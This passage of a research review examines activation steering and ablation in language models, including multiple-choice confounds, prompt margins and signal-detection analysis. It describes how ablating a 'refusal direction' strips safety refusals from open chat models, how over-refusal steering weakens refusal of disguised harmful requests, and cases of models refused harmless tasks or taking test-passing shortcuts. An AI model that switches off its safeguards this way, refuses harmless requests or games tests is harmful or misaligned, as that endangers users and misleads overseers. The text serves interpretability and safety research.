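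### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Nadaf expected steering to fail when the model held no information about the answer. To check for such information he used the logit lens. A model normally applies a final normalisation and an output matrix W to its last activation to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same two steps to the activation at an earlier layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = W · normalise(h at layer ℓ)

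This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Nadaf applied the lens to unsteered prompts without examples and counted a success if the first token of the correct answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering and the lens both succeeded on 58 and both failed on one. On three, the lens succeeded but steering failed. On the other ten, steering succeeded although the lens did not find the answer at any layer. The clearest case was capitals in the base Llama, with a steering accuracy of 0.88 and a lens score of at most 0.056.

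The exact counts are uncertain because Nadaf gives ten such cases in one table and 14 in another. One of the ten, naming a word's category in the base Llama, had an average steering accuracy of 0.085, which is below his own threshold. He also states that steering matched or beat the lens on every task in every model, which conflicts with the three cases where only the lens succeeded.

The scoring method may partly explain the low lens scores. For capitals, the best layer was layer 32, Llama's last, where the lens just gives the model's own next-token prediction. After steering, the highest lens score was still only 0.078, even though steering could bring the model to 88% correct answers. One likely reason is that a steered answer counts as correct if the capital appears anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens score counts only the next token. If the model writes a line break or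 "the" before the capital, the answer therefore counts for steering but not for the lens.

Nadaf also trained a small neural network to predict the answers from the activations, and it recovered them in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five cases involve the object-colour task. So few colours are common that a control network trained on shuffled answers did just as well by guessing those colours, so a failure on this task is weak evidence that the information was absent.

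The vectors themselves provide better evidence. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to them, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated fragments, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any item in the task. He concludes that the vectors carry something like an instruction, which later layers turn into an answer. This is plausible, partly because "hot" and "tall" need different answers, so a vector that always made the same tokens more likely would not help with both. Such a vector can succeed in a multiple-choice test, though.

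### Reassigning the answer letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* Their main dataset, NormBank, contains descriptions of behaviour in a setting, each rated as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the ship's engineer but expected of the chef. The test has three steps.

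1. They build a vector that should move the model from one rating to another, such as from taboo to expected. In all the prompts for this step, A means taboo, B means normal and C means expected. They record the activations at the word "Answer:", just before the model chooses a letter.
2. They freeze the vector, along with its layer, its position and its strength.
3. They give the model new scenarios in which the letters have different meanings, and measure whether steering favours the letter that now means "expected" or the letter that used to.

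Suppose the new key is A = expected, B = taboo, C = normal, and steering raises the log-probability of C by 2, lowers that of A by 1 and leaves that of B unchanged. Measured by meaning, the effect is the change for A minus the change for B, or −1. Measured by the old letters, it is the change for C minus the change for A, or +3. Under the original key, both calculations would give +3, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them.

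Gao and colleagues ran this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length and averaged over three pairs of ratings:

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect by old letter | Effect by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
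| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The effect on the old letters stayed large under every key, while the effect on the intended rating nearly vanished or reversed under three of them. The vector still had some effect through meaning. Suppose that it adds one amount to an answer for its meaning and another for its letter. Over all six keys, every rating appears equally often with every letter, so the letters' contribution cancels in the last column, and that column's average, 1.0, is the part due to meaning. Likewise, the other column's average, 3.6, is the part due to the letters. The two sum to 4.6, almost exactly the gain under the original key, so this simple model fits well, and more than three quarters of the apparent control over social judgement was a push towards particular letters.

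Gao and colleagues then varied the order of the options and replaced A, B, C with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The effect depended more on the symbol than on its position in the list. It also weakened a great deal with the new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B, C to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with numbers. The vector therefore seems to act mainly on the letters, with some carry-over to similar symbols. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the effect followed the old symbol more than the meaning, but in Qwen2.5-7B it was stronger by meaning (2.20) than by symbol (1.55).

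The unsteered models were only moderately accurate, scoring 47% to 51% where guessing gives 33%. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the scenarios that a model judged correctly under all six keys, the old letter still had the larger effect, so confusion about the new keys doesn't explain the result.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

To find out how the letters entered the vector, Gao and colleagues looked for the directions that control them. They computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits on many training prompts. Each gradient points in the direction that changes the model's preference between those letters fastest. A few directions, between 4 and 16 depending on the model, summarised most of the gradients. They then split the steering vector into the part that lies within these directions and the part at right angles to all of them:

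v = v(letters) + v(rest), with ‖v‖² = ‖v(letters)‖² + ‖v(rest)‖²

The letter part of the steering vector, used alone, kept 96.3% of the effect on the old letters, while the rest of the vector kept 1.0%. The letter part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length, which is 39% of its length (√0.154). A random vector in a space of several thousand dimensions would have well under 1% of its squared length in so few directions, so the steering vector was already strongly aligned with them.

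The split partly follows from how the researchers chose these directions. They picked ones that move the letters, so the remaining 84.6% of the vector, which is at right angles to them, can't move the letters much. Its effect by meaning was also close to zero, which is more informative because it means that removing the letter part did not reveal a social judgement. A vector made only from the letter gradients, without any comparison between taboo and expected behaviour, had almost twice the original vector's effect on the old letters. A vector can therefore score high in the original format without containing anything about social norms.

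The vector's effect also depends on when the activations are recorded. At "Answer:", the model has already read the options, so the difference between its activations for "expected" and "taboo" scenarios partly reflects whether it is about to write C or A. When the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the effect on the old letters fell by 98%. But the effect measured by meaning also fell, so recording earlier did not produce a vector that better isolated meaning.

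The result also depended on steering depth. The main experiment steered three quarters of the way through each model. Halfway through, with vectors of equal length, the effect by meaning was larger on average than the effect by old letter. This may help explain a result that Gao and colleagues present as a difference between tasks. On sentences labelled for logical entailment, the overall pattern was the same as on NormBank, with Qwen again the exception. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the effect by meaning was larger under all five new keys. But for that dataset, they steered three of the four models at about half depth, where the effect by meaning was also larger on NormBank. Running both datasets at both depths would show whether the depth or the task is responsible.

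### Why steering looks more robust to rephrasing

Other studies have found steering to be robust to changes in the prompt. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models' tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Their steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on arguments it judged correctly and on those it judged wrongly. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut the measure of bias from 44 to 6 points. Valentino and colleagues then had GPT-4.5 write new versions of the instructions and chose one at random for each test. The best steering strength changed somewhat, but steering remained about as effective.

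This doesn't contradict the results on NormBank, because a rephrased instruction that still asks for "valid" or "invalid" leaves the answer words in place. The vectors also seem to act partly on the answer words. Valentino and colleagues found that negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths improved it on invalid ones, which would also happen if the vectors simply made one of the two words more likely. Their measure of bias includes the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a model that says "invalid" too often would score better on both accuracy and bias if steering made it say "valid" more often regardless of the argument. Asking the model to reply with two new code words, and swapping their meanings, would test whether the vectors act on the answer words.

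*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, by Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), tests whether edits to a model's stored state carry over between programming languages. Each edit was meant to make the model write a different function from the one in the prompt, for example one that multiplies digits instead of adding them. The researchers computed the edits from prompts in other programming languages and counted a success if the program ran and passed six tests. In three recent models, chosen because they kept the necessary information in an accessible place, these edits in most cases worked nearly as well as edits computed in the same language. However, the task descriptions in the main experiment had exactly the same wording throughout, which Christensen and colleagues say probably contributed to the high success rate. The result is therefore stronger evidence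 about changing the programming language than about changing the wording.

The type of answer explains part of the difference between these studies and NormBank. Promoting a fixed set of tokens can't produce the right plural for every noun or a working program in several languages, so the vectors of Nadaf and of Christensen and colleagues must affect something earlier than the output. NormBank's answers are three letters whose meanings stay the same across questions, so a vector can change the answer just by favouring one letter. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's answers followed the meaning more than the letters on the same NormBank questions.

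The results also depend on how researchers build the vector. Gao and colleagues built a second vector by averaging over all six keys, so that no letter went with one rating more than another. With this vector, the effect by meaning was larger on average than the effect by old symbol, and Mistral was the only model in which the effect by symbol was still slightly larger. The gain under the original key fell from 4.62 to 1.26 because the letters' contribution had been removed, so the lower figure is a better estimate of how far the vector moves the model's judgement. Gao and colleagues tested this vector on the same six keys they used to build it, so it could do worse with unfamiliar labels. For a similar reason, Christensen and colleagues averaged over programming languages, which tends to cancel whatever is specific to one language and keep what the prompts share. Tan and colleagues' experiments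 showed that balancing doesn't remove every such bias, since their results were uneven across letters.

The studies also differ in how they measure success. Gao and colleagues fixed the layer and strength before they changed the labels. Nadaf took the best layer and strength, and Valentino and colleagues looked at a range of strengths, so in these two studies a vector that needs retuning for each prompt could still count as robust. Valentino and colleagues also summarise their results as accuracy divided by bias, a ratio that becomes unstable when the bias is small. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the ratio rose from 16 to 94 while accuracy rose by only one percentage point, because the bias fell from 5.4 to 1.0.

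A steering vector can change answers to multiple-choice questions but not open-ended ones, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues tested the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama-2 models with both kinds of question. For hallucination and refusal, swapping the letters A and B changed the average effect by 10% at most. This is weak evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the letters, because if each letter marks the behaviour in half of the questions, swapping them only exchanges the two halves and leaves the average the same. In open-ended answers, which three language models scored from 0 to 10, the hallucination vector raised the score by 1.60. The sycophancy vector raised it by 1.11, although it had not increased the multiple-choice measure. The refusal vector had greatly increased the multiple-choice measure but did not increase refusals in the open-ended answers.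 The refusal scores from one of the three scoring models did not change at all, so many of these answers may already have been at one end of the scale, where steering could have little effect on the score.

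## Prompts near and far from a change in behaviour

The apparent effect of a steering vector depends partly on how the model responds to each prompt without steering. If a model already refuses nearly every request in a test set, steering it towards refusal can't add many refusals. Nearly any disturbance can change its answer to a prompt on which it is almost undecided. The behavioural boundary is the point at which the model is equally likely to show the target behaviour or not, which is a propensity of m = 0 when there are two possible answers. A prompt's margin is the distance of its unsteered propensity from the boundary, so prompts at m = −4 and m = +4 both have a margin of 4 logits, on opposite sides.

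### The same push at different margins

For two answers, softmax gives the target a probability of p = σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). If steering adds s logits, the probability becomes σ(m + s). The slope of σ at any point is p(1 − p), so for a small push

change in probability ≈ s × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary, where it equals 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For a push of s = 1:

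| Propensity before | Probability before | Probability after | Change, in percentage points | s × p(1 − p), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 25 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The change at the boundary is about 400 times the change at −8. One logit isn't really a small push, so the approximation is rough, especially far from the boundary. Far below the boundary, p is close to e^m, so one logit multiplies the probability by about 2.7 at any starting point. At the boundary, it multiplies the probability by only 1.5. A researcher who reports ratios could therefore conclude that this steering works best on the most resistant prompts, while reporting differences would suggest that it works worst on them.

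Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, so a rise from 1.8% to 4.7% has no visible effect. The answer changes only if the propensity was negative before the push and is positive after it, so m must lie between −s and 0. Suppose m lies between −1 and 0 for 400 of the 1,000 prompts in one test set, but for only 30 of the 1,000 in another. The same vector, raising the propensity by one logit on every prompt, changes 40% of the answers in the first set and 3% in the second.

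In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), the researchers set the size of the push directly by adding a fixed amount to the logits of tokens typical of the target style. They leave the activations unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, accuracy was 64.67% when they added 1.0 and 84.53% when they added 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. They explain that adding 1.0 was too weak to overcome the model's preference for words that fitted the context, while the larger amounts made it choose words that didn't fit. The 20-point gain from adding another 0.5 suggests that 1.0 was only slightly too small to change many of the model's choices.

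In real models, activation steering shifts the logits by different amounts on different prompts, although the derivation assumes the same shift for all of them. This is most obvious on anti-steerable prompts like those that Braun and colleagues found. The shift isn't proportional to steering strength either, because each layer rescales an activation to a standard size before using it. When λ is very large, the rescaled version of h + λv points almost exactly along v, whatever h was. Increasing λ further then changes very little, and most of the information about the prompt has disappeared from that position. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this limit and also finds that the effect on next-token probabilities can rise and then fall as strength increases.

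The equal push is still a useful baseline, because it shows how much variation between prompts to expect from their starting points alone. To find out whether the vector itself acts differently on different prompts, a researcher has to look at the change in m. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this by choosing the combination of steering layer and strength that most increases the score of the correct answer relative to a wrong answer suggested by the user, whether or not the model's choice changes. This method counts progress on prompts far from the boundary, but it also counts a move from −10 to −8 the same as one from −1 to +1, although only the second would matter to a user.

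### Why success near the boundary is weak evidence

The model's answer to a prompt at m = −0.2 will change in response to any push of more than 0.2 logits. Suppose that random vectors of the same length as the steering vector move propensities by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They would flip the answer to this prompt about a third of the time, but the answer to a prompt at −2 only about three times in 100,000. If the steering vector flips both answers, nearly all the evidence that it differs from a random vector comes from the prompt at −2.

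Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect. Liu and Chu measured an effect of wording large enough to suggest that rewording could easily flip a prompt that starts within one logit of the boundary, although their choice of templates may account for part of the effect.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in models that answer questions about images. The researchers made changes to the images that a viewer would hardly notice, such as a slight shift in exposure, and checked whether the model's final answer changed. On a set of reasoning questions with pictures, the answer changed for 9.6% of inputs in GPT-5.5, 21.7% in Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% in Gemma-3-12B.

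To find where the answers went wrong, they compared the model's next-token predictions for the original and altered images after the same preceding text. They define "margin" as the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities, so each token has a margin, rather than each prompt. The margin was below 0.3 in 93.0% of cases where the two predictions differed, compared with 11.7% where they agreed. If only two tokens were possible, a margin of 0.3 would mean probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, or a difference of about 0.6 logits.

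The derivation predicts this, since a small disturbance can change the top choice only if the top two are close. But a change is still unlikely when the gap is small. The predictions agreed on 88,071 tokens and differed on 2,775, so even among tokens with a gap below 0.3, only about one in five differed. Above 0.3, about one in 400 did. All of these tokens come from cases in which the final answer changed, so both rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

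Jung and colleagues used the gap to decide when to steer. They compared original images with altered versions that changed the model's answer, and estimated a few directions along which the activations had shifted. They then reduced the activation's component along these directions only when the model was nearly undecided. For the reasoning questions with changed exposure, this restored 64.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers to the original and preserved 87.9% of the answers that had not flipped.

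The restored answers are weak evidence that the directions represent whatever caused the flips. VCD, an existing method that contrasts the model's predictions for different versions of the image, restored 60.7% of the flipped answers in the same test without using such directions. It kept slightly fewer of the stable answers (84.6%). When a model is nearly undecided, different interventions can bring back the same answer. A random direction, applied at the same tokens and removing the same amount, would be a better test of whether the chosen directions matter.

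### Floors and ceilings

Failure far from the boundary is just as hard to interpret. A behaviour may be at a ceiling, where the model always shows it, or at a floor, where the model never does. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found both in one experiment in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They studied three reasons for a model to withhold an answer: the question is ambiguous, it concerns something the model can't know, or it asks for something harmful. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed in one phrase. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because there are several films of that name, but adding "2006" makes it clear.

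They built a difference-of-means vector from 64 pairs for each reason for abstaining and tested it on 128 others, using Qwen3-4B. Adding the vectors at some middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous and unknowable questions. On harmful requests, the unsteered model already abstained every time, so the rate stayed at 1.0 after steering. This result alone would have hidden the vector's effect, which was clear from other tests: adding the same vector made the model abstain on harmless requests, and subtracting it lowered abstention on harmful ones. On answerable questions, the model abstained so rarely that subtraction could barely lower the rate.

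Testing both members of each pair, with steering in both directions, therefore made it possible to detect an effect in some of the tests. It doesn't show how far the harmful requests were from the boundary, since a propensity of +5 or +20 could produce a rate of 1.0. Itai and colleagues sampled three responses to each question and had a language model judge whether each was an abstention. Sampling can't detect small changes near a floor. If steering raised the probability of a response from 0.03% to 0.09%, as in the last row of the table, 10,000 samples would contain about three such responses before steering and nine after. Comparing logits avoids this problem when the target behaviour has a fixed answer.

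*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tried to measure a ceiling effect across many values by steering several models towards values such as benevolence and scoring the models' answers to a questionnaire. Steering raised a value's score less when the unsteered score was higher, with correlations of −0.66 and −0.74 for two kinds of steering. The researchers conclude that some values gained little because their scores were already near the top of the scale, not because the steering vectors were ineffective.

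A ceiling is one of several possible explanations for this pattern. The gain is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so a high unsteered score automatically lowers it. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the unsteered score and the gain would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The reported values are close to that, so they are weak evidence for a ceiling. Comparing the steered scores with the highest possible score would test for a ceiling more directly.

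### When the prompt outweighs the vector

An instruction can also move a prompt so far from the boundary that steering no longer changes the answer. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built vectors for the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model descriptions it had written of these characters and used linear regression to find directions in its activations that predicted their questionnaire scores.

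In a test of the extraversion vector, the model had to choose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten, five typical of an extravert ("I make friends easily") and five typical of an introvert ("I have little to say"). As the steering strength increased, the mix of statements it chose changed in unevenly spaced steps, as one would expect if each statement has its own margin and crosses the boundary at a different strength. A vector built from average activations over the prompt worked fairly smoothly, while one built from the last token didn't steer reliably.

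When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character to the system prompt, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried. They suggest a hierarchy in which instructions in natural language dominate changes to the activations. But the description left little room for steering to increase extraversion, so only steering towards introversion could test whether the vector still worked. The lack of effect in that direction has two possible explanations. The vector may have changed the logits just as much as before but failed to overcome a much larger margin, or the description may have changed the activations so that later layers no longer responded to the vector. The logits could distinguish between these explanations, but the choice of statements can't.

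Steering harder to overcome a large margin often damages the text. In Frising and Balcells's experiments, responses became gibberish beyond a strength of 0.4. Becker and colleagues found that about a quarter of their prompts showed no meaningful change in logit difference at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed it, but the completions often became incoherent or wandered off topic. Once that happens, a positive logit difference no longer shows that the model would give the target answer in any useful sense. A failure on a distant prompt may therefore mean that no strength can change the answer without breaking the model. That is a limit on control, and it doesn't show that the direction is unrelated to the behaviour.

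### Comparing prompts by their starting point

It is tempting to attribute any difference between tests to the baseline, the rate of the behaviour without steering. A pilot experiment by Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, shows why this needs care. Usman gave small models programming tasks that were impossible to do properly. In one condition, a follow-up message said that a shortcut was acceptable as long as the visible tests passed, and in another it calmly asked for a truthful answer. The difference between the average activations in these two conditions gave a "pressure" vector. Usman then tested steering on four questions with two options, where option B was always the shortcut:

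| Model | Probability of B, unsteered | Steered towards pressure | Steered towards calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |

Steering had the expected effect in the model that started near the boundary and the opposite effect in the one that started further away. Distance from the boundary can't explain this reversal, because the factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so a large margin can shrink an effect but can't change its direction. The effect wasn't especially small either. Converting the average probabilities to logits gives changes of roughly −0.3 and +0.7 in the smaller model, compared with +0.3 and −0.3 in the larger one.

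The two baselines also come from different models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of model size. Usman added the vector at the smaller model's last layer, where only a final normalisation and the output matrix remain before the logits. A vector added there raises or lowers the logit for the letter B by nearly the same amount on every prompt, as in the experiments with reassigned letters. Since B always marked the shortcut, the reversal may show only that the vector happened to raise A's logit relative to B's in that model. Usman also warns that four questions may be too few to reveal a stable effect.

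No published study seems to have grouped a large set of prompts by unsteered margin and compared one vector's effect across the groups. Tan and colleagues related unsteered propensity to how well steering transfers between settings, and the study of values above compared whole values, but neither grouped individual prompts by margin. The steerability slope doesn't provide this comparison either. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe it as measuring a model's response beyond its baseline preference, so two datasets can have the same slope and very different starting points.

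Grouping the prompts by margin would show how much of the variation between them comes from the vector. If the change in logits is about the same in every group, the uneven changes in behaviour come from the prompts' different starting margins. If the change shrinks or reverses in some groups, later layers respond differently to the vector on those prompts. The average over all the prompts would still depend on how many the evaluation takes from each group.

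### Moving a threshold without telling cases apart better

A steering vector can make a model give more correct answers of one kind just by making it more likely to give that answer to every prompt. Psychologists separate this from a real improvement using signal detection theory, in which an observer says "yes" whenever the evidence for a signal exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) measures how far apart the evidence is for cases with and without the signal, and the criterion (c) measures where the threshold lies between them.

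Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of cases with the signal that receive a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of cases without it that do:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on a normal distribution, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the observer needs a lot of evidence to say "yes". These formulas assume the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

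The propensity m can serve as the evidence. Suppose a model judges whether buildings are unsafe, and its propensity to answer "unsafe" averages −0.5 for unsafe buildings and −2.5 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. It answers "unsafe" when m is above 0, which gives a hit rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, so d′ = 2 and c = 1.5. Steering that adds 1.5 logits to every case raises these rates to 84% and 16%, which lowers c to 0 but leaves d′ at 2. If half of the buildings are unsafe, accuracy rises from 65% to 84%, although the model is no better at distinguishing unsafe buildings from safe ones.

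The difference between sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) also shows on a graph if each question has a score for the strength of its evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) plots the rate of "yes" answers against such a score to study when language models decide to act. The steepness of the curve corresponds to d′, so better discrimination makes the curve steeper. The point where the curve crosses the boundary corresponds to c, which changes when an equal push on every question moves the curve sideways.

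Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, applied this analysis to a steered model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first describes the damage and then labels the building Green, Yellow or Red, where Red means unsafe. Zhou built a "fear" vector from the difference between the model's average activations on frightening and neutral scenes, after filtering out pictures of disasters and damaged buildings. Stronger settings made the model much less accurate at recognising the emotions in the original kind of scene, so Zhou fixed a modest strength before testing on 65 buildings, of which 37 were unsafe. The numbers of correct and false Red labels below follow from the published rates and totals:

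| Condition | Correct Red labels (of 37) | False Red labels (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 0 | 1.521 | 1.354 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | 1.028 | −0.161 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.107 | 2.168 |
| Random vector of equal length | 12 | 2 | 0.922 | 0.904 |

Adding the fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings labelled Red from 27.0% to 75.7%. The false alarms show that the model mainly became more likely to label buildings Red, whether or not they were unsafe. An evaluation limited to unsafe buildings would have missed this and found a large improvement in recognising damage. A happiness vector barely changed the share of unsafe buildings labelled Red, and the small change from a random vector was not statistically significant, so the effect was not a general result of disturbing the model or adding any emotion. Zhou couldn't test whether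 fear differs from other negative emotions, because no strength of the sadness vector left the model working properly.

The fall in d′ is less certain than the change in the criterion c. The unsteered model gave no false alarms, and z(0) is infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. If the unsteered model had given one false alarm, its corrected d′ would have been about 1.03, almost the same as with the fear vector. The criterion would still have moved from about 1.1 to −0.16. When the vector was subtracted, the model never said Red, so d′ in that condition comes entirely from the correction.

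Zhou also tested whether a simpler adjustment could do the same as steering. Zhou lowered the probability needed for a Red label until the unsteered model also produced 38 of them. This gave a d′ of only 0.529, with 25 correct and 13 false labels, compared with 28 and 10 for steering. If the vector had added the same amount to every building's propensity to be labelled Red, the two methods would have picked the same 38 buildings. They didn't, so the vector must have affected some buildings more than others. But the difference is only three correct labels in 65 cases, so it's too early to say that steering is the better way to move a threshold.

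A lower c describes the pattern of answers and doesn't show where in the model the change took place. Steering only while the model described the photographs produced 94.4% of the effect, and steering only while it chose a label, with the description held fixed, produced 5.6%. The vector therefore did not act by lowering a threshold at the final decision, even though the overall results look as if it had. The average severity of the damage reported in the descriptions rose both when Zhou added the vector and when Zhou subtracted it, so the vector's effect was not simply to make the descriptions more alarming.

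### Borderline requests and clearly harmful ones

Refusal raises the same problem, because when a vector makes a model comply more often, the effect may or may not depend on what the request is for. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a dangerous one. They tested several ways of steering models to accept such requests and checked whether the intervention was specific, meaning that it changed only the intended behaviour.

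An intervention on a model can be specific in three ways. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and can still do unrelated tasks. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour that should not change, such as refusing clearly harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it keeps this behaviour when the prompts change, including when someone disguises a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards.

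Most of the methods reduced over-refusal while mostly preserving general ability and the refusal of plainly harmful requests. Refusal of disguised harmful requests became less reliable in every model, even with methods designed to protect the refusal of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for disguised requests lay closer to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests can affect both.

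Differences in refusal margin may explain why the first two results can look better than they are. If the unsteered model refuses plainly harmful requests by a wide margin and borderline ones by a narrow margin, an equal push towards compliance will change only its answers to the borderline requests. The intervention would then look precise even if it added nothing to the model's existing ability to distinguish harmless from harmful requests. If disguised requests lie nearer the boundary, testing the same push on them would reveal its lack of precision. Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with borderline requests from compliance with harmful ones, which would favour a push of the right size.

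This explanation remains untested because the margins weren't measured. A researcher could test it by comparing harmless and harmful requests that the unsteered model refuses by the same margin. A vector that specifically corrects over-refusal should raise the model's propensity to comply with the harmless requests and leave its propensity to comply with the harmful ones unchanged. If the vector instead pushes towards compliance in general, both propensities would rise by about the same amount.

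## Experiments that remove a direction instead of adding one

Ablation tests whether a model needs a direction by removing it from the model's activations. It can only remove what an activation already contains, so its effect depends on the prompt. The effect also depends on choices that are easy to overlook: what value replaces the removed one, which layers are ablated, and how many directions are removed.

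### What replaces the removed value

The ablation formula given earlier sets an activation's component along a unit vector u to zero. A more general version sets it to any value c:

h′ = h − (u·h − c)u

Researchers use four kinds of value for c:

- zero
- the mean of u·h over a dataset
- the value of u·h on another prompt, which they call resampling
- an optimised constant, chosen so that the model's predictions suffer as little as possible on average

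The choice matters most when the component is large on every prompt. Suppose that u·h is 22 on prompts with the behaviour and 18 on prompts without it:

| Value of c | Change on prompts with the behaviour | Change on prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22 | −18 |
| 20, the mean of all prompts | −2 | +2 |
| 18, the mean of prompts without the behaviour | −4 | 0 |

All three versions erase the difference between the two kinds of prompt, because every prompt ends up at c. Setting c to 0 also removes 18 units that all prompts share. If the model then behaves differently, the cause could be the loss of either these shared units or the 4 units that distinguish the prompts.

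Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt with a counterpart that differs only in the relevant respect, such as a true statement and a false one. If the component is a on the prompt and a′ on its counterpart, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing a with c gives

dose = 2(m − c)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves a prompt's value unchanged, 0 moves it to the pair's midpoint, and −1 replaces it with its counterpart's value. For a prompt with the behaviour in the table, replacing the value with the overall mean is a dose of 0, while replacing it with zero is a dose of −10, far outside the range between the two prompts. The overall mean isn't a dose of 0 for every pair. If another pair has values of 23 and 22, replacing 23 with the mean of 20 is a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that in an ordinary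 ablation the dose depends on the data and differs from prompt to prompt.

An optimised constant reduces the damage from an unsuitable value, but researchers fit it to a particular set of prompts, so it may suit others less well.

The number of layers matters because later layers can write a component back after an earlier removal. Ablating at every layer prevents this. To remove several directions at once, researchers collect unit vectors at right angles to each other as the columns of a matrix Q, and subtract everything that lies within their span:

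h′ = h − QQᵀh

### The refusal direction

Ablation changes an activation by u·h − c, so it does almost nothing on a prompt where u·h is already close to c. Testing whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour therefore requires prompts on which the unaltered model shows that behaviour, while testing for side effects requires prompts on which it doesn't. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of prompt to test 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

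They computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose one of the resulting vectors. These selection sets included only harmful instructions that the model was more likely to refuse than answer, and harmless ones that it was more likely to answer than refuse. Removing the chosen vector had to reduce refusal and leave predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged, and adding it had to induce refusal.

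The necessity test used 100 new harmful instructions. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction at every layer and position cut the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. This rate is the share of answers containing stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a low value doesn't mean that every answer was harmful. A separate classifier judged 15% of the ablated model's answers safe. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the ablated 70B version explained that the evidence shows otherwise.

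To test whether the vector was sufficient to cause refusal, Arditi and colleagues added it at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. One declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Subtracting the vector from Llama-3 8B's activations reduced refusal as much as ablation did, but it impaired the model more on harmless text. On such text written by the model itself, the average loss (the negative log-probability per token) was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. Ablation changes activations on harmless text less than those on harmful text, because activations on harmless text contain less of the direction.

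Ablation barely changed scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse. Part of the loss depends on which vector is removed. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to find other refusal directions, and the TruthfulQA drop was about 40% smaller when they removed these instead.

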